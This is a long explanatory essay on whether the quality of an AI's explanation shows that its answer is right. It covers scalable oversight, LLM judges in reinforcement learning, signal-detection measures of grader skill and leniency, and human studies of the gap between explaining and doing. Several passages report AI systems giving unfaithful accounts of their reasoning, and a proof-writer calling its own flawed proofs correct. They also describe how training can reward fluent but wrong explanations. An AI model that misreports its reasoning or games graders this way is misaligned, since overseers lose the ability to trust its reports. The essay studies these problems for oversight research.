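# When the quality of an AI's explanation predicts whether its answer is correct

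## Why graders read explanations, and what they assume

Current large language models, which are programs that write text, seldom return a bare answer. When asked for a diagnosis, a proof or a code fix, they usually add an explanation, meaning any text that supports the answer or purports to. The grader, either a person or, increasingly, a second AI model, must then decide whether to accept the answer, and often has little besides the explanation to judge it by. How much the explanation reveals about whether the answer is right depends on assumptions that people rarely state.

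Suppose a user who knows some algebra asks a model to prove a math olympiad inequality that they could not have proved themselves. The model returns a page of tidy notation that ends with the inequality, and each line seems to follow from the one before. A step in the middle may divide by an expression that can equal zero, but the user cannot tell at reading speed. An answer key would not help, because the question already states the conclusion. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) starts from the problem that models increasingly give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, and that reading such an argument is not enough by itself to settle whether to accept its claim.

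### Why so much depends on the grader

For some tasks, nobody needs to read the explanation because a program can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists the tasks that lack such a checker: proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend).

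Grading gets harder as models improve. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) focuses on training, where the problem is to supply accurate supervision to increasingly powerful models. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024) described the job as answering yes-or-no questions without access to the truth, such as whether a statement is true or whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long task. Much of the field hopes, as Leike does, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. That hope is reasonable when somebody has already pointed out a bug, but less so when the grader must find the flaw unaided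 in text written by the model under review.

Some proposals rely on explanations by design. In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the judge assesses the arguments and not the underlying task.

A grader's verdict affects a model's later answers when it is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version. The model writes eight answers to one request, a judge model scores each from 0 to 9, and the training weight of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four answers that score 8, 6, 6 and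 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.4, so the weights are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm then makes the wording of the top answer more likely and the wording of the bottom answer less likely. The formula uses only the scores, not whether the answers are correct, so if the 8 goes to a fluent proof with an error in it, the model becomes more likely to write proofs of that kind.

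Large developers train this way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, simple rules and test cases are enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained also grades its own answers, using rubrics, or written grading criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in reports on three other Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though developers often document the practice only in part. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that neither DeepSeek-V4 nor the Kimi reports state whether the judge's scores are calibrated, that is, whether answers scored at 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time.

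In mathematical proof, the explanation and the answer are the same text. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs without a reference solution. It gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. They used these grades as the reward for a second model that wrote proofs. When the second model had to write a proof and assess it in the same pass, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found mistakes. A model's assurance that its own argument is correct is therefore a poor substitute for a grader's check.

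### Kinds of explanation and kinds of quality

A grader may be reading a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Because the trace comes first, it can shape the answer. But *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that traces often read like logical derivations while omitting factors that affected the result.

Outside users of the leading commercial models rarely see more of the trace than a summary. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that on recent models even the summary is off by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with hidden reasoning and an optional summary. A grader who reads a summary is therefore judging one model's account of another model's text.

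A post-hoc justification is an argument that a model writes after its answer is fixed, usually because a user asked why. A statement of method explains how to solve a type of problem (add the units, carry, add the tens) and doesn't have to work through the specific problem.

When people call an explanation "good", they can mean that it is plausible, valid or faithful. A plausible explanation is convincing to read. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes plausibility as an appearance of coherence, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid. A valid explanation has true steps that support the conclusion. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer.

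A small example separates the three. A user asks a model whether 119, 133 and 187 are prime, and the model correctly says no each time. The user then asks about 221. The model again says no, which is right, but suppose that the only cause is the run of earlier noes. Consider three explanations it might give:

- "221 is divisible by 7, so it is not prime." This is plausible only. It sounds like arithmetic, but 7 times 31 is 217, and no such division took place.
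- "221 = 15² − 2²." This is valid only. A difference of two squares always factorises, here into 13 times 17, but a reader who has forgotten the rule will find the line baffling, and the model did not use it.
- "The last three numbers were not prime, so this one is not either." This is faithful only. It is a bad argument and reads like one.

All three explanations accompany a correct answer. If the user then asks about 223, which is prime, the run of noes will lead the AI to answer no again, and a reader could have anticipated that mistake only from the faithful explanation.

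The three qualities also differ in how hard they are for a grader to judge. A grader can judge plausibility just by reading, though the judgment varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation whose technical terms convince a layperson while a doctor sees the flawed reasoning. Checking validity takes work and often expertise. Faithfulness cannot be judged from the text alone. To measure it, Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had a second model alter particular facts in the questions, estimated how much each fact affected the answers, and compared the result with the facts that the explanations presented as influential. On medical questions, some explanations were wrong about which evidence had affected the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that a model can accurately describe the reasoning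 that led it to a mistake, so a faithful explanation does not guarantee a right answer.

### Four premises

A grader who accepts an answer because its explanation is good draws an inference, and written out in full the inference has four premises:

1. Whoever can explain a method can carry it out.
2. A sound written argument goes with a right answer.
3. Graders can tell a sound explanation from a plausible one.
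4. These links survive when developers train models, or select their answers, for the grader's approval.

Premise 1 matters most when the explanation only describes a method, because the grader must then assume that the model followed the method correctly. A full proof shows the steps, so the grader relies more on premises 2 and 3.

Premise 2 is true by definition for a complete deductive proof, because a conclusion entailed by true steps must be true. Most explanations are not complete proofs. A diagnosis, for example, can follow sensibly from the symptoms and still be wrong. Shao and colleagues point out that a model can also reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, so a grader who rejects every bad argument will reject some right answers.

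Premise 3 concerns how well a grader separates right answers from wrong ones, not how readily the grader accepts answers in general. Premise 4 follows from the training rule above, which strengthens whatever earns approval. An explanation can earn approval by being sound or merely by looking sound, so a correlation between good explanations and right answers measured before this training may not hold after it.

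### Explaining as a sign of understanding

Premise 1 comes from the way people judge one another. A teacher who hears a pupil give a clear explanation of long division expects the pupil to be able to do it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, trace this habit to the view that understanding is a single thing in the mind that supports many abilities: explaining something, doing it, predicting it, finding errors in it, and reasoning about what would happen if it were different. On this view, each ability is evidence of the others. Lacking one is also evidence of not understanding, which is why people say that someone who can't explain something doesn't really understand it. Queloz and Beckmann call this view "monophonic" and accept that it works well enough for people, but they hold that it is unsafe for language models.

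Queloz and Beckmann begin with a doctor who has a perplexing case and must decide how far to trust a model's diagnosis. A score of 95 per cent on a diagnostic benchmark is not enough to decide this, because a model can reach that score through shortcuts that fail on unusual patients, and the doctor consulted the model because this patient is unusual. They argue that only something that persists inside the model from case to case could justify trust in a new one. They therefore turn to interpretability research on the computations inside models. There they find what they call polyphony, in which many mechanisms of uneven reliability run in parallel and combine with, duplicate or drown out one another.

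Addition is the clearest example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another determines only that it ends in 5. The model needs both to get 95. Researchers also searched GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, twenty times for a set of components sufficient for one task, penalizing reused connections, and found multiple sets with little overlap. In another study, mechanisms that responded to how believable a syllogism's content was outweighed a mechanism that correctly assessed its logical form.

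If different abilities can rely on separate mechanisms, skill at one does not guarantee skill at another. When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the schoolbook procedure of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. That method is sound, but Claude had not used it. Queloz and Beckmann also cite a case in which another model, GPT-4o, explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it. A failure also does not prove that a model lacks a sound method. The method may be present but inactive, misapplied, overridden by other mechanisms or limited by too little computation.

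The addition case is limited evidence against relying on explanations, because Claude's answer was right and its explanation was plausible and valid, though not faithful. A grader who accepted 95 because of the explanation would have made no mistake. The case removes one reason to expect a model that explains well to also perform well, which is that both abilities come from the same source. They might still be correlated for another reason. For example, a topic that is common in the training text could make a model good at both. A dependable correlation would be enough for a grader, whatever its cause. The rhyme case is closer to what a grader should worry about, because the explanation was right and the performance was wrong.

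Queloz and Beckmann also consider the objection that human minds are divided too. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents, Daniel Dennett wrote of multiple drafts, and Daniel Kahneman of a fast and a slow system. If human minds are divided and we can still infer from a person's good explanation that they can do the task, then division alone cannot be why that inference fails for models.

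The reply concedes that people who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often discover, when they try to explain it, that their knowledge is fragmented. But they can connect the fragments by writing down an explanation, testing it and revising it until it is coherent. Through some mixture of internal coordination and outside support, a person's abilities occur together reliably enough for others to treat them as one understanding. On this view, language models have not reached that point.

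This makes the contrast between people and models a matter of degree, and it could shrink. Queloz and Beckmann report that written working helps models coordinate what they can already do. In one experiment they cite, researchers steered a model without reasoning training towards a suitable next move, such as planning, checking or backtracking, and closed most of the gap with a fully trained reasoning model. Premise 1 may therefore be safer for a model that works through its method in writing than for one that answers at once. The reply also depends on a noticeable correlation in people between skill at explaining and skill at doing, for which Queloz and Beckmann give no figures. They acknowledge that most of their evidence about mechanisms comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and they offer it as proof of what such systems can contain. Under their similarly cautious definition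 of AI understanding, a claim that a model understands something may extend across a range of cases, but extending it from one ability to another requires separate evidence for each.

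## How to measure what an explanation tells a grader

A grader's verdict is evidence of whether an answer is right only if right and wrong answers receive that verdict at different rates. If a grader accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right. Explanations can change both rates at once, and researchers who combine the rates in different ways can reach opposite conclusions from the same verdicts.

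In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so its base rate is 90 per cent. One grader judges only the answers, and an equally skilled grader judges the same answers with explanations attached.

| | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 720 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| With explanations | 828 (92%) | 60 (60%) |

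With explanations, the grader accepts 108 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones.

### What a single verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. Without explanations it is 80/40, or 2, so a right answer is twice as likely as a wrong one to be accepted. With explanations it falls to 92/60, or about 1.53. For a rejection, the ratio is the share of wrong answers rejected divided by the share of right answers rejected. Explanations raise it from 60/20, or 3, to 40/8, or 5. A ratio of 1 would mean the verdict carried no information.

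Bayes' rule converts a likelihood ratio into the probability that a particular answer is right. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. *Bayes at the Bedside*, a paper on biomarkers in multiple sclerosis, gives this form of the rule for medical tests, and it works equally well for graders:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

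Before any verdict, the odds that an answer is right are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. An acceptance raises them to 18 to 1 without explanations (94.7 per cent), but only to 13.8 to 1 with them (93.2 per cent). The odds that an answer is wrong start at 1 to 9. A rejection raises them to 3 to 9 without explanations (25 per cent) and to 5 to 9 with them (36 per cent). A rejection is stronger evidence of an error when the grader sees explanations, because the grader then rejects only the answers that look worst. But the grader also rejects fewer answers, 112 instead of 240, and most of the rejected answers are still right.

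The base rate can matter more than the test. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72 per cent of cancers and clears 93 per cent of men without the disease, giving a positive result a likelihood ratio of 10.3. For an 80-year-old man with a prior probability of cancer of 80 per cent, a positive result raises the probability to about 98 per cent. For a 25-year-old with a prior probability of 0.5 per cent, the same result leaves it below 5 per cent. Similarly, if the model in the example were right only half the time, an answer that the grader accepted without seeing explanations would have a 67 per cent chance of being right, not 94.7 per cent. When nearly every answer a grader accepts is right, this may therefore be because the model is usually right, rather than because the grader judges well.

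### Separating skill from leniency

The explanations in the example could have made the grader better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the grader an impression of how well supported it is. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers look better than some right ones, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The grader accepts every answer whose impression is above some cut-off.

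Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The decision criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. Both are in units of the curves' standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Here acceptance counts as the "yes" response and a right answer as the signal, so H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted:

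d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the area under the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies below the centre, so z of 50 per cent is 0, while z of 84 per cent is about +1 and z of 16 per cent is about −1. A d' of 0 means the grader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the grader leans towards accepting answers.

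Without explanations, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.25, so d' is about 1.10 and c is −0.29. With explanations, z(H) is 1.41 and z(F) is 0.25, so d' is about 1.15 and c is −0.83. The explanations hardly changed the grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they made the grader much more lenient.

This reading assumes that both sets of impressions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d' is otherwise not independent of leniency. Accept-or-reject verdicts cannot test either assumption. Graded ratings, such as "probably correct" and "definitely correct", can test whether the standard deviations are equal, because each step on the scale is a separate cut-off with its own H and F. A small change in d', such as the one from 1.10 to 1.15, could easily come from a slight mismatch between the assumed distributions and the grader's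 real impressions.

Studies differ in which verdict they count as "yes". *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the convention above, while *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a rejection as "yes" and a flawed answer as the signal. Swapping the convention leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in *Beyond Accuracy* means a grader biased toward rejecting answers.

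### Why the measures disagree

Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar measure. Without explanations, the grader correctly accepts 720 answers and correctly rejects 60, for an accuracy of 78 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which without explanations is the average of 80 and 60 per cent. Set beside the other measures, they give this picture:

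| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | How the explanations look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 78% | 86.8% | Helpful |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 66% | Harmful |
| Discriminability (d') | 1.10 | 1.15 | Roughly neutral |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2 | 1.53 | Harmful |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 3 | 5 | Helpful |

Raw accuracy rises because right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one. The explanations raise the grader's success on right answers by 12 percentage points and lower it on wrong ones by 20, so raw accuracy improves whenever more than 62.5 per cent of the model's answers are right. On a harder set of questions, with half the answers wrong and the same success rates, raw accuracy would fall from 70 to 66 per cent. A grader can also get high raw accuracy without doing any work. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or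 Just Convincing?* that a rater who accepts everything from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 90 per cent, which is higher than either grader in the example.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how raw accuracy can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge. In one case, two judges checked 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and Judge B only 47, but Judge B raised fewer false alarms. Judge B scored higher on raw accuracy, by 90 per cent to 85, but lower on balanced accuracy, by 75 per cent to 81.

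Collot and colleagues base their case for balanced accuracy on what happens when a judge compares two models. The measured gap between the models equals the real gap multiplied by H − F, known as Youden's J. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. The grader without explanations would accept 76 per cent of the first model's answers and 72 per cent of the second's, shrinking the ten-point gap to four points. With explanations, it would accept 88.8 and 85.6 per cent, a gap of only 3.2 points. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it ranks judges in the same order. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2 per cent of the time, against 67.5 per cent for raw accuracy.

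Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, objects to averaging the two success rates in this way, because the average still mixes skill with leniency. Wixted imagines two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. One correctly recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and mistakes 16 per cent of the new ones for old. The other has rates of 98 and 50 per cent. Their balanced accuracies are 84 and 74 per cent, but both have a d' of about 2, so they differ only in how readily they say "old".

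The fall in balanced accuracy in the 1,000-answer example has the same cause. If both graders had set their cut-offs at the midpoint, their balanced accuracy would have been about 71 per cent without explanations and 72 per cent with them. Whether the explanations are harmless depends on whether anyone can correct the grader's leniency. If a developer can make an AI judge stricter, d' shows how good its verdicts could become. If the verdicts go straight into a benchmark or a training run, the leniency makes the results worse, and balanced accuracy reflects this.

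A grader is sometimes right to be lenient. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best cut-off that depends on the base rate and the stakes. Here, the cut-off is the odds that an answer is wrong, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes of judging a wrong answer to the stakes of judging a right one. If the stakes are equal, the cut-off is 1/9, so the grader should accept an answer unless its impression is more than nine times as typical of wrong answers as of right ones. If the stakes are nine times higher for wrong answers, the best cut-off is the neutral one. The explanations in the example prevent 108 mistaken rejections and cause 20 mistaken acceptances, so they are worth having if a mistaken acceptance is less than 5.4 times as bad as a mistaken rejection. That may be true of restaurant recommendations but probably not of cancer diagnoses.

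### Agreement, trust and the supply of wrong answers

Some studies measure how often people agree with the model. In the example, agreement rises from 76 to 88.8 per cent, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the extra answers people accepted were right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people agree with AI outputs more often whether or not the outputs were correct. Trust ratings have the same problem. If explanations raise average trust from 6 to 7 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers, people trust the model more but are no better at deciding when to trust it. Ratings become informative once researchers report them separately for right and wrong answers.

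Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are correct, since two graders who accept everything agree perfectly. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for agreement by chance, but Collot and colleagues note that they still measure consistency, not accuracy. They also note that these statistics can fall close to zero when one kind of answer is rare, even for a judge that handles the rare kind well.

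Estimating F requires wrong answers, and a study of a good model may contain very few. With 100 answers and a 90 per cent base rate, only ten are wrong, and the rise from 40 to 60 per cent acceptance is a difference of two answers. A grader whose long-run rate is 40 per cent would accept six or more out of ten by chance about one time in six. With 100 wrong answers, a change that large would almost never happen by chance.

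Small samples also distort d'. If a grader accepts none of the wrong answers, z(F) is minus infinity and d' has no finite value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. The corrected rate for zero acceptances is then 4.5 per cent with ten wrong answers and 0.5 per cent with 100. For a grader who accepts 80 per cent of right answers, d' would be about 2.5 with ten wrong answers and 3.4 with 100, although the observed rates are identical.

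Collot and colleagues say a test set should ideally have equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, but acknowledge that such sets are hard to build because nobody knows the correct labels in advance. A balanced set may also make graders stricter than they would be in ordinary use, if they notice that half the answers are wrong. Habibzadeh cites a similar pattern in medicine, from a review of 23 meta-analyses in which tests cleared a smaller share of healthy people where the disease was more common. A criterion measured on a balanced set may therefore not apply to a model that is right nine times in ten.

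### Correlation across answers and effect on a fixed answer

A study with good measures and plenty of wrong answers can still address either of two questions. The first is whether better explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers can study this by collecting many answers and correlating explanation quality with correctness, and the result bears on premise 2, that sound reasoning goes with right answers. The second is whether showing graders an explanation improves their verdicts on the same answer. Only an experiment on graders can answer that question.

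Explanation quality can correlate with correctness simply because both depend on how hard the question is. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 answers are to easy questions and 200 are to hard ones, and that the model gets 95 per cent of the easy questions and 70 per cent of the hard ones right, which again makes 900 right answers. Suppose also that it writes a tidy explanation for every easy question and a muddled one for every hard question, whether or not its answer is right. Tidy explanations then accompany 760 of the 900 right answers and 40 of the 100 wrong ones, so tidiness has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Among the easy questions alone, the ratio is exactly 1, because every answer has a tidy explanation. A grader can learn from tidiness only whether the question is easy or hard, so it does not help a grader who already knows that, and it does not help any grader choose between two answers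 to the same question.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a starker version in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times, and all ten answers score 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers score 0. They measure the score by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

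The same gap appears in real data. Zhou and colleagues tested scores based on how strongly a model favours each next piece of text, on five models answering mathematics and science questions. On average across the benchmarks, every score was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to useless for picking out the right answers to a given question.

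Well-calibrated confidence scores can still fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that is right 95 per cent of the time on easy questions and 5 per cent on hard ones, and reports those figures as its confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every answer to the same question gets the same score. In the paper's experiments, the method with the smallest calibration error gave the right answer a higher score than the wrong one in only 52.2 per cent of pairs from the same question, compared with 62.3 per cent for a less well calibrated method.

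Question difficulty can also confound findings about the explanations themselves. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that questions with longer responses tend to have lower accuracy, but leaves open whether models write more because a question is hard or go wrong because they write more. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controls for the question when correlating features of reasoning traces with correctness. Pooling easy and hard questions can create a correlation or hide one. Claude 3.7 showed no significant correlation across a whole set of science questions, but did among the hard graduate-level ones.

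To measure how an explanation affects a verdict, researchers have to hold the answer fixed. Cai and colleagues gave AI judges the same image, question and proposed answer and changed only the explanation. Of their 180 main answers, 96 were wrong and 84 right, so they could estimate both H and F. Chen and colleagues likewise kept each recommendation and its evidence constant while varying the account of how the model had reached the recommendation. Zhu and colleagues compared verdicts on an answer with and without its justification, using a score that gives errors the same weight as correct answers.

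Studies of people often count only some of the verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines the hit rate as the probability that a person accepts correct advice and the false-alarm rate as the probability that they accept incorrect advice, but it counts only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the AI's. These rates therefore describe how people respond to being contradicted. They exclude cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start, so they are not directly comparable with the H and F of a grader who judges every answer.

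## People who can explain a method but not use it, and the reverse

Since the 1970s, psychologists and education researchers have studied how closely people's ability to explain a method is linked to their ability to use it. They find a moderate link in many settings and none in some experiments. Their results are a useful comparison for the gap between explaining and doing in language models.

A grader who judges work by its explanation would accept bad work from someone who can state a method correctly but cannot use it, and would reject good work from someone who can use a method well but cannot state it.

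### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, produced both failures. Their participants controlled simple computer simulations, the best known of which is a sugar factory. On each turn a participant chose how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and tried to bring production to a target of 9,000 tons. The program followed a rule that participants could not see:

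output = 2 × workforce − previous output

Workforce and output each run from 1 to 12, in units of 100 workers and 1,000 tons. On about two-thirds of turns, the program also moves the result one unit up or down at random.

The obvious strategy, hiring the number of workers that seems to suit the target and keeping it fixed, works badly. Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just produced 6,000. Hiring 900 workers gives 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. Keeping them for another turn gives 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons, and output keeps swinging between the two, apart from random shifts. Hiring 700 or 800 workers at the start would have given 8,000 or 10,000 tons, and the experimenters counted both as on target.

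Afterwards, participants answered written questions about the system. In one, a factory had 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and participants had to say what it would produce if the workforce then changed to 900.

Practice improved participants' control of the systems but not their answers to questions about them, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Berry and Broadbent also had some participants talk while they worked (concurrent verbalisation). Talking alone had no effect, but participants who both received instruction and talked controlled the systems better. Perhaps instruction gave people useful knowledge that they applied only when they had to put their decisions into words.

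Only the instruction result counts against premise 1, that anyone who can explain a method can carry it out. Instructed participants would have impressed an examiner more than uninstructed ones, but they would not have run the factory any better.

Participants who controlled the systems better tended to answer questions less accurately. Nine of the ten correlations between control and answers were negative, and the average was −0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Only one of the ten was statistically significant on its own. Broadbent and colleagues took such results as evidence of two modes of learning. In one, people learn selectively and with effort, and can report what they learned. In the other, they passively accumulate information about which events go together.

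### Why good controllers may know fewer answers

Berry later co-wrote a simpler explanation of the negative correlations. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, point out that 12 levels of output and 12 of workforce make 144 possible transitions from one state of the factory to the next. A participant who soon reaches the target and stays near it sees the same few transitions repeatedly, while one who keeps missing may see many more. The questionnaire draws its items from all 144, so the worse controller has come across more of the answers.

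In their first experiment, 38 students played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who had seen a larger number of distinct transitions hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The students correctly answered 56 per cent of questions about transitions they had seen and 39 per cent of questions about the others.

The direct correlation between control and answers was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Buchner and colleagues suspected that the sample mixed different kinds of learner, and used a statistical analysis to divide it into two groups. The correlation was −0.73 among the 28 students with intermediate results and +0.61 among the other ten, who had either learned very little or mastered both tasks. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the analysis sorted students by the same two scores it then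 correlated.

One would expect the ability to do a task and the ability to explain it to be positively correlated in a group of people at the extremes of learning. A beginner who has learned nothing does badly at both, and someone who has worked out the equation can choose the right workforce and calculate every answer. Buchner and colleagues cite Sanderson (1989) for this second case. *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* describes four experiments on when the two abilities are associated and when they are not. The participants solved equations of unknown form by trial and error. On this account, the gap between doing and explaining occurs in the middle of learning, when people rely on remembered cases and have not yet found the rule.

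In a second experiment, with 81 students, some had to reach a new target in every block, so they saw more transitions than students whose target stayed the same (39.5 against 31.1 on average). By the earlier explanation, they should have answered more questions correctly, but they answered fewer (8.2 out of 24 against 9.7). Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students saw too many transitions to remember them well.

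Control scores are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a student with a false account of the factory could still get an average score. Five of the 38 students in the first experiment wrote that it was important to employ about 900 workers to get 9,000 tons. This is the poor strategy described above, but simulated players who always employed 900 workers hit the target on an average of 10.3 of 30 turns, helped by the random shifts. The real students hit it on about 8 turns in the first block and 9 in the second.

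Buchner and colleagues apply their conclusion only to the negative correlations and say that it has no bearing on other evidence that control and verbal knowledge can change separately. Their conclusion doesn't explain why verbal instruction improved people's answers without improving their control.

### Sorting sounds by a rule

A recent experiment found both failures in the same people. In *Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* (2026), Seiler, Cazzetta and colleagues played 152 students one-second sounds made of short pulses of noise. After each sound, the student pressed one of two keys and was shown whether the choice was correct. Correct choices earned money. Each student completed three rounds of 170 sounds, each with a different hidden rule based on the number of pulses, the irregularity of the gaps between groups of pulses, or whether more of the pulses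 came in the first or the second half.

After each round, students described the rule in their own words, and an expert marked the descriptions without knowing whose they were. Seiler and colleagues counted a student as having learned the task if they reached 70 per cent correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Hidden rule | Learned the task | Stated the rule | Learned, among those who stated it | Learned, among those who did not |
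|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pulses | 97% | 89% | 99% | 82% |
| Irregularity | 41% | 29% | 69% | 30% |
| First or second half | 12% | 5% | 20% | 12% |

For the irregularity rule, 21 per cent of all students learned the task but could not state the rule, and 9 per cent stated the rule but did not learn the task. For the easy rule, the figures were 9 and 1 per cent. For the hardest rule, almost no one who learned the task could state the rule. Only about eight students stated it, so the 20 per cent in the last row is very uncertain.

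The likelihood ratios used for graders' verdicts also apply here. About 49 per cent of students who learned the irregularity task stated its rule correctly, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not learn it, so a correct statement was about 3.2 times as common among learners. Overall, 41 per cent of students learned the task, but among those who stated the rule correctly, 69 per cent did. The other 31 per cent could state the rule but not reliably follow it.

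Some of that third may reflect generous marking. "The decision rule was about the regularity of the sounds" counted as a correct description, although it leaves out which key goes with which kind of sound. A student could also have worked out the rule too late to use it, or understood it but been unable to hear the difference between the sounds.

### Concepts and procedures in school mathematics

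Researchers in mathematics education study a related gap between conceptual and procedural knowledge. In *Not a One-Way Street* (2015), Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star define conceptual knowledge as knowledge of abstract, general principles, and procedural knowledge as knowledge of the steps that accomplish a goal. In the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, knowing that the two sides stand for the same quantity is conceptual knowledge, and knowing how to fill the blank is procedural knowledge. Conceptual knowledge includes understanding that people cannot put into words, so it is not quite the same as being able to explain. Researchers measure it by asking pupils for definitions and explanations, and by asking them to judge methods they have not seen before.

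In *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics*, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali (1999) tested whether teaching children one kind of knowledge gives them the other. The 86 children were about ten years old. Most children of that age get the problem above wrong, either by adding the numbers before the equals sign (12) or by adding all four (15).

The experimenters randomly divided the children who could not solve such problems into three groups. Seventeen heard a lesson on the concept that the numbers after the equals sign must add up to the same amount as the numbers before it, with no method or solutions. Fifteen heard a lesson on a procedure, which was to add just the 4 and the 5 because there is a 3 on each side. Sixteen had no lesson.

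On new problems of the same form, 93 per cent of the procedure group used a correct procedure, and so did 82 per cent of the concept group, who had to find one for themselves. The next day the children tried ten altered problems, in which the blank had moved, the operation was multiplication, or no number appeared on both sides. The concept group solved an average of 5.9 and the procedure group 1.7. The children without a lesson averaged 2.7, but only because four of them solved all ten. The other twelve averaged 0.25.

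The procedure group mostly abandoned the method they had learned and went back to adding the wrong numbers. They seldom misapplied it. Only 13 per cent of them tried a correct procedure on every altered problem, compared with 59 per cent of the concept group. The two groups did about equally well on standard problems, so a test with only those problems would not have shown the difference.

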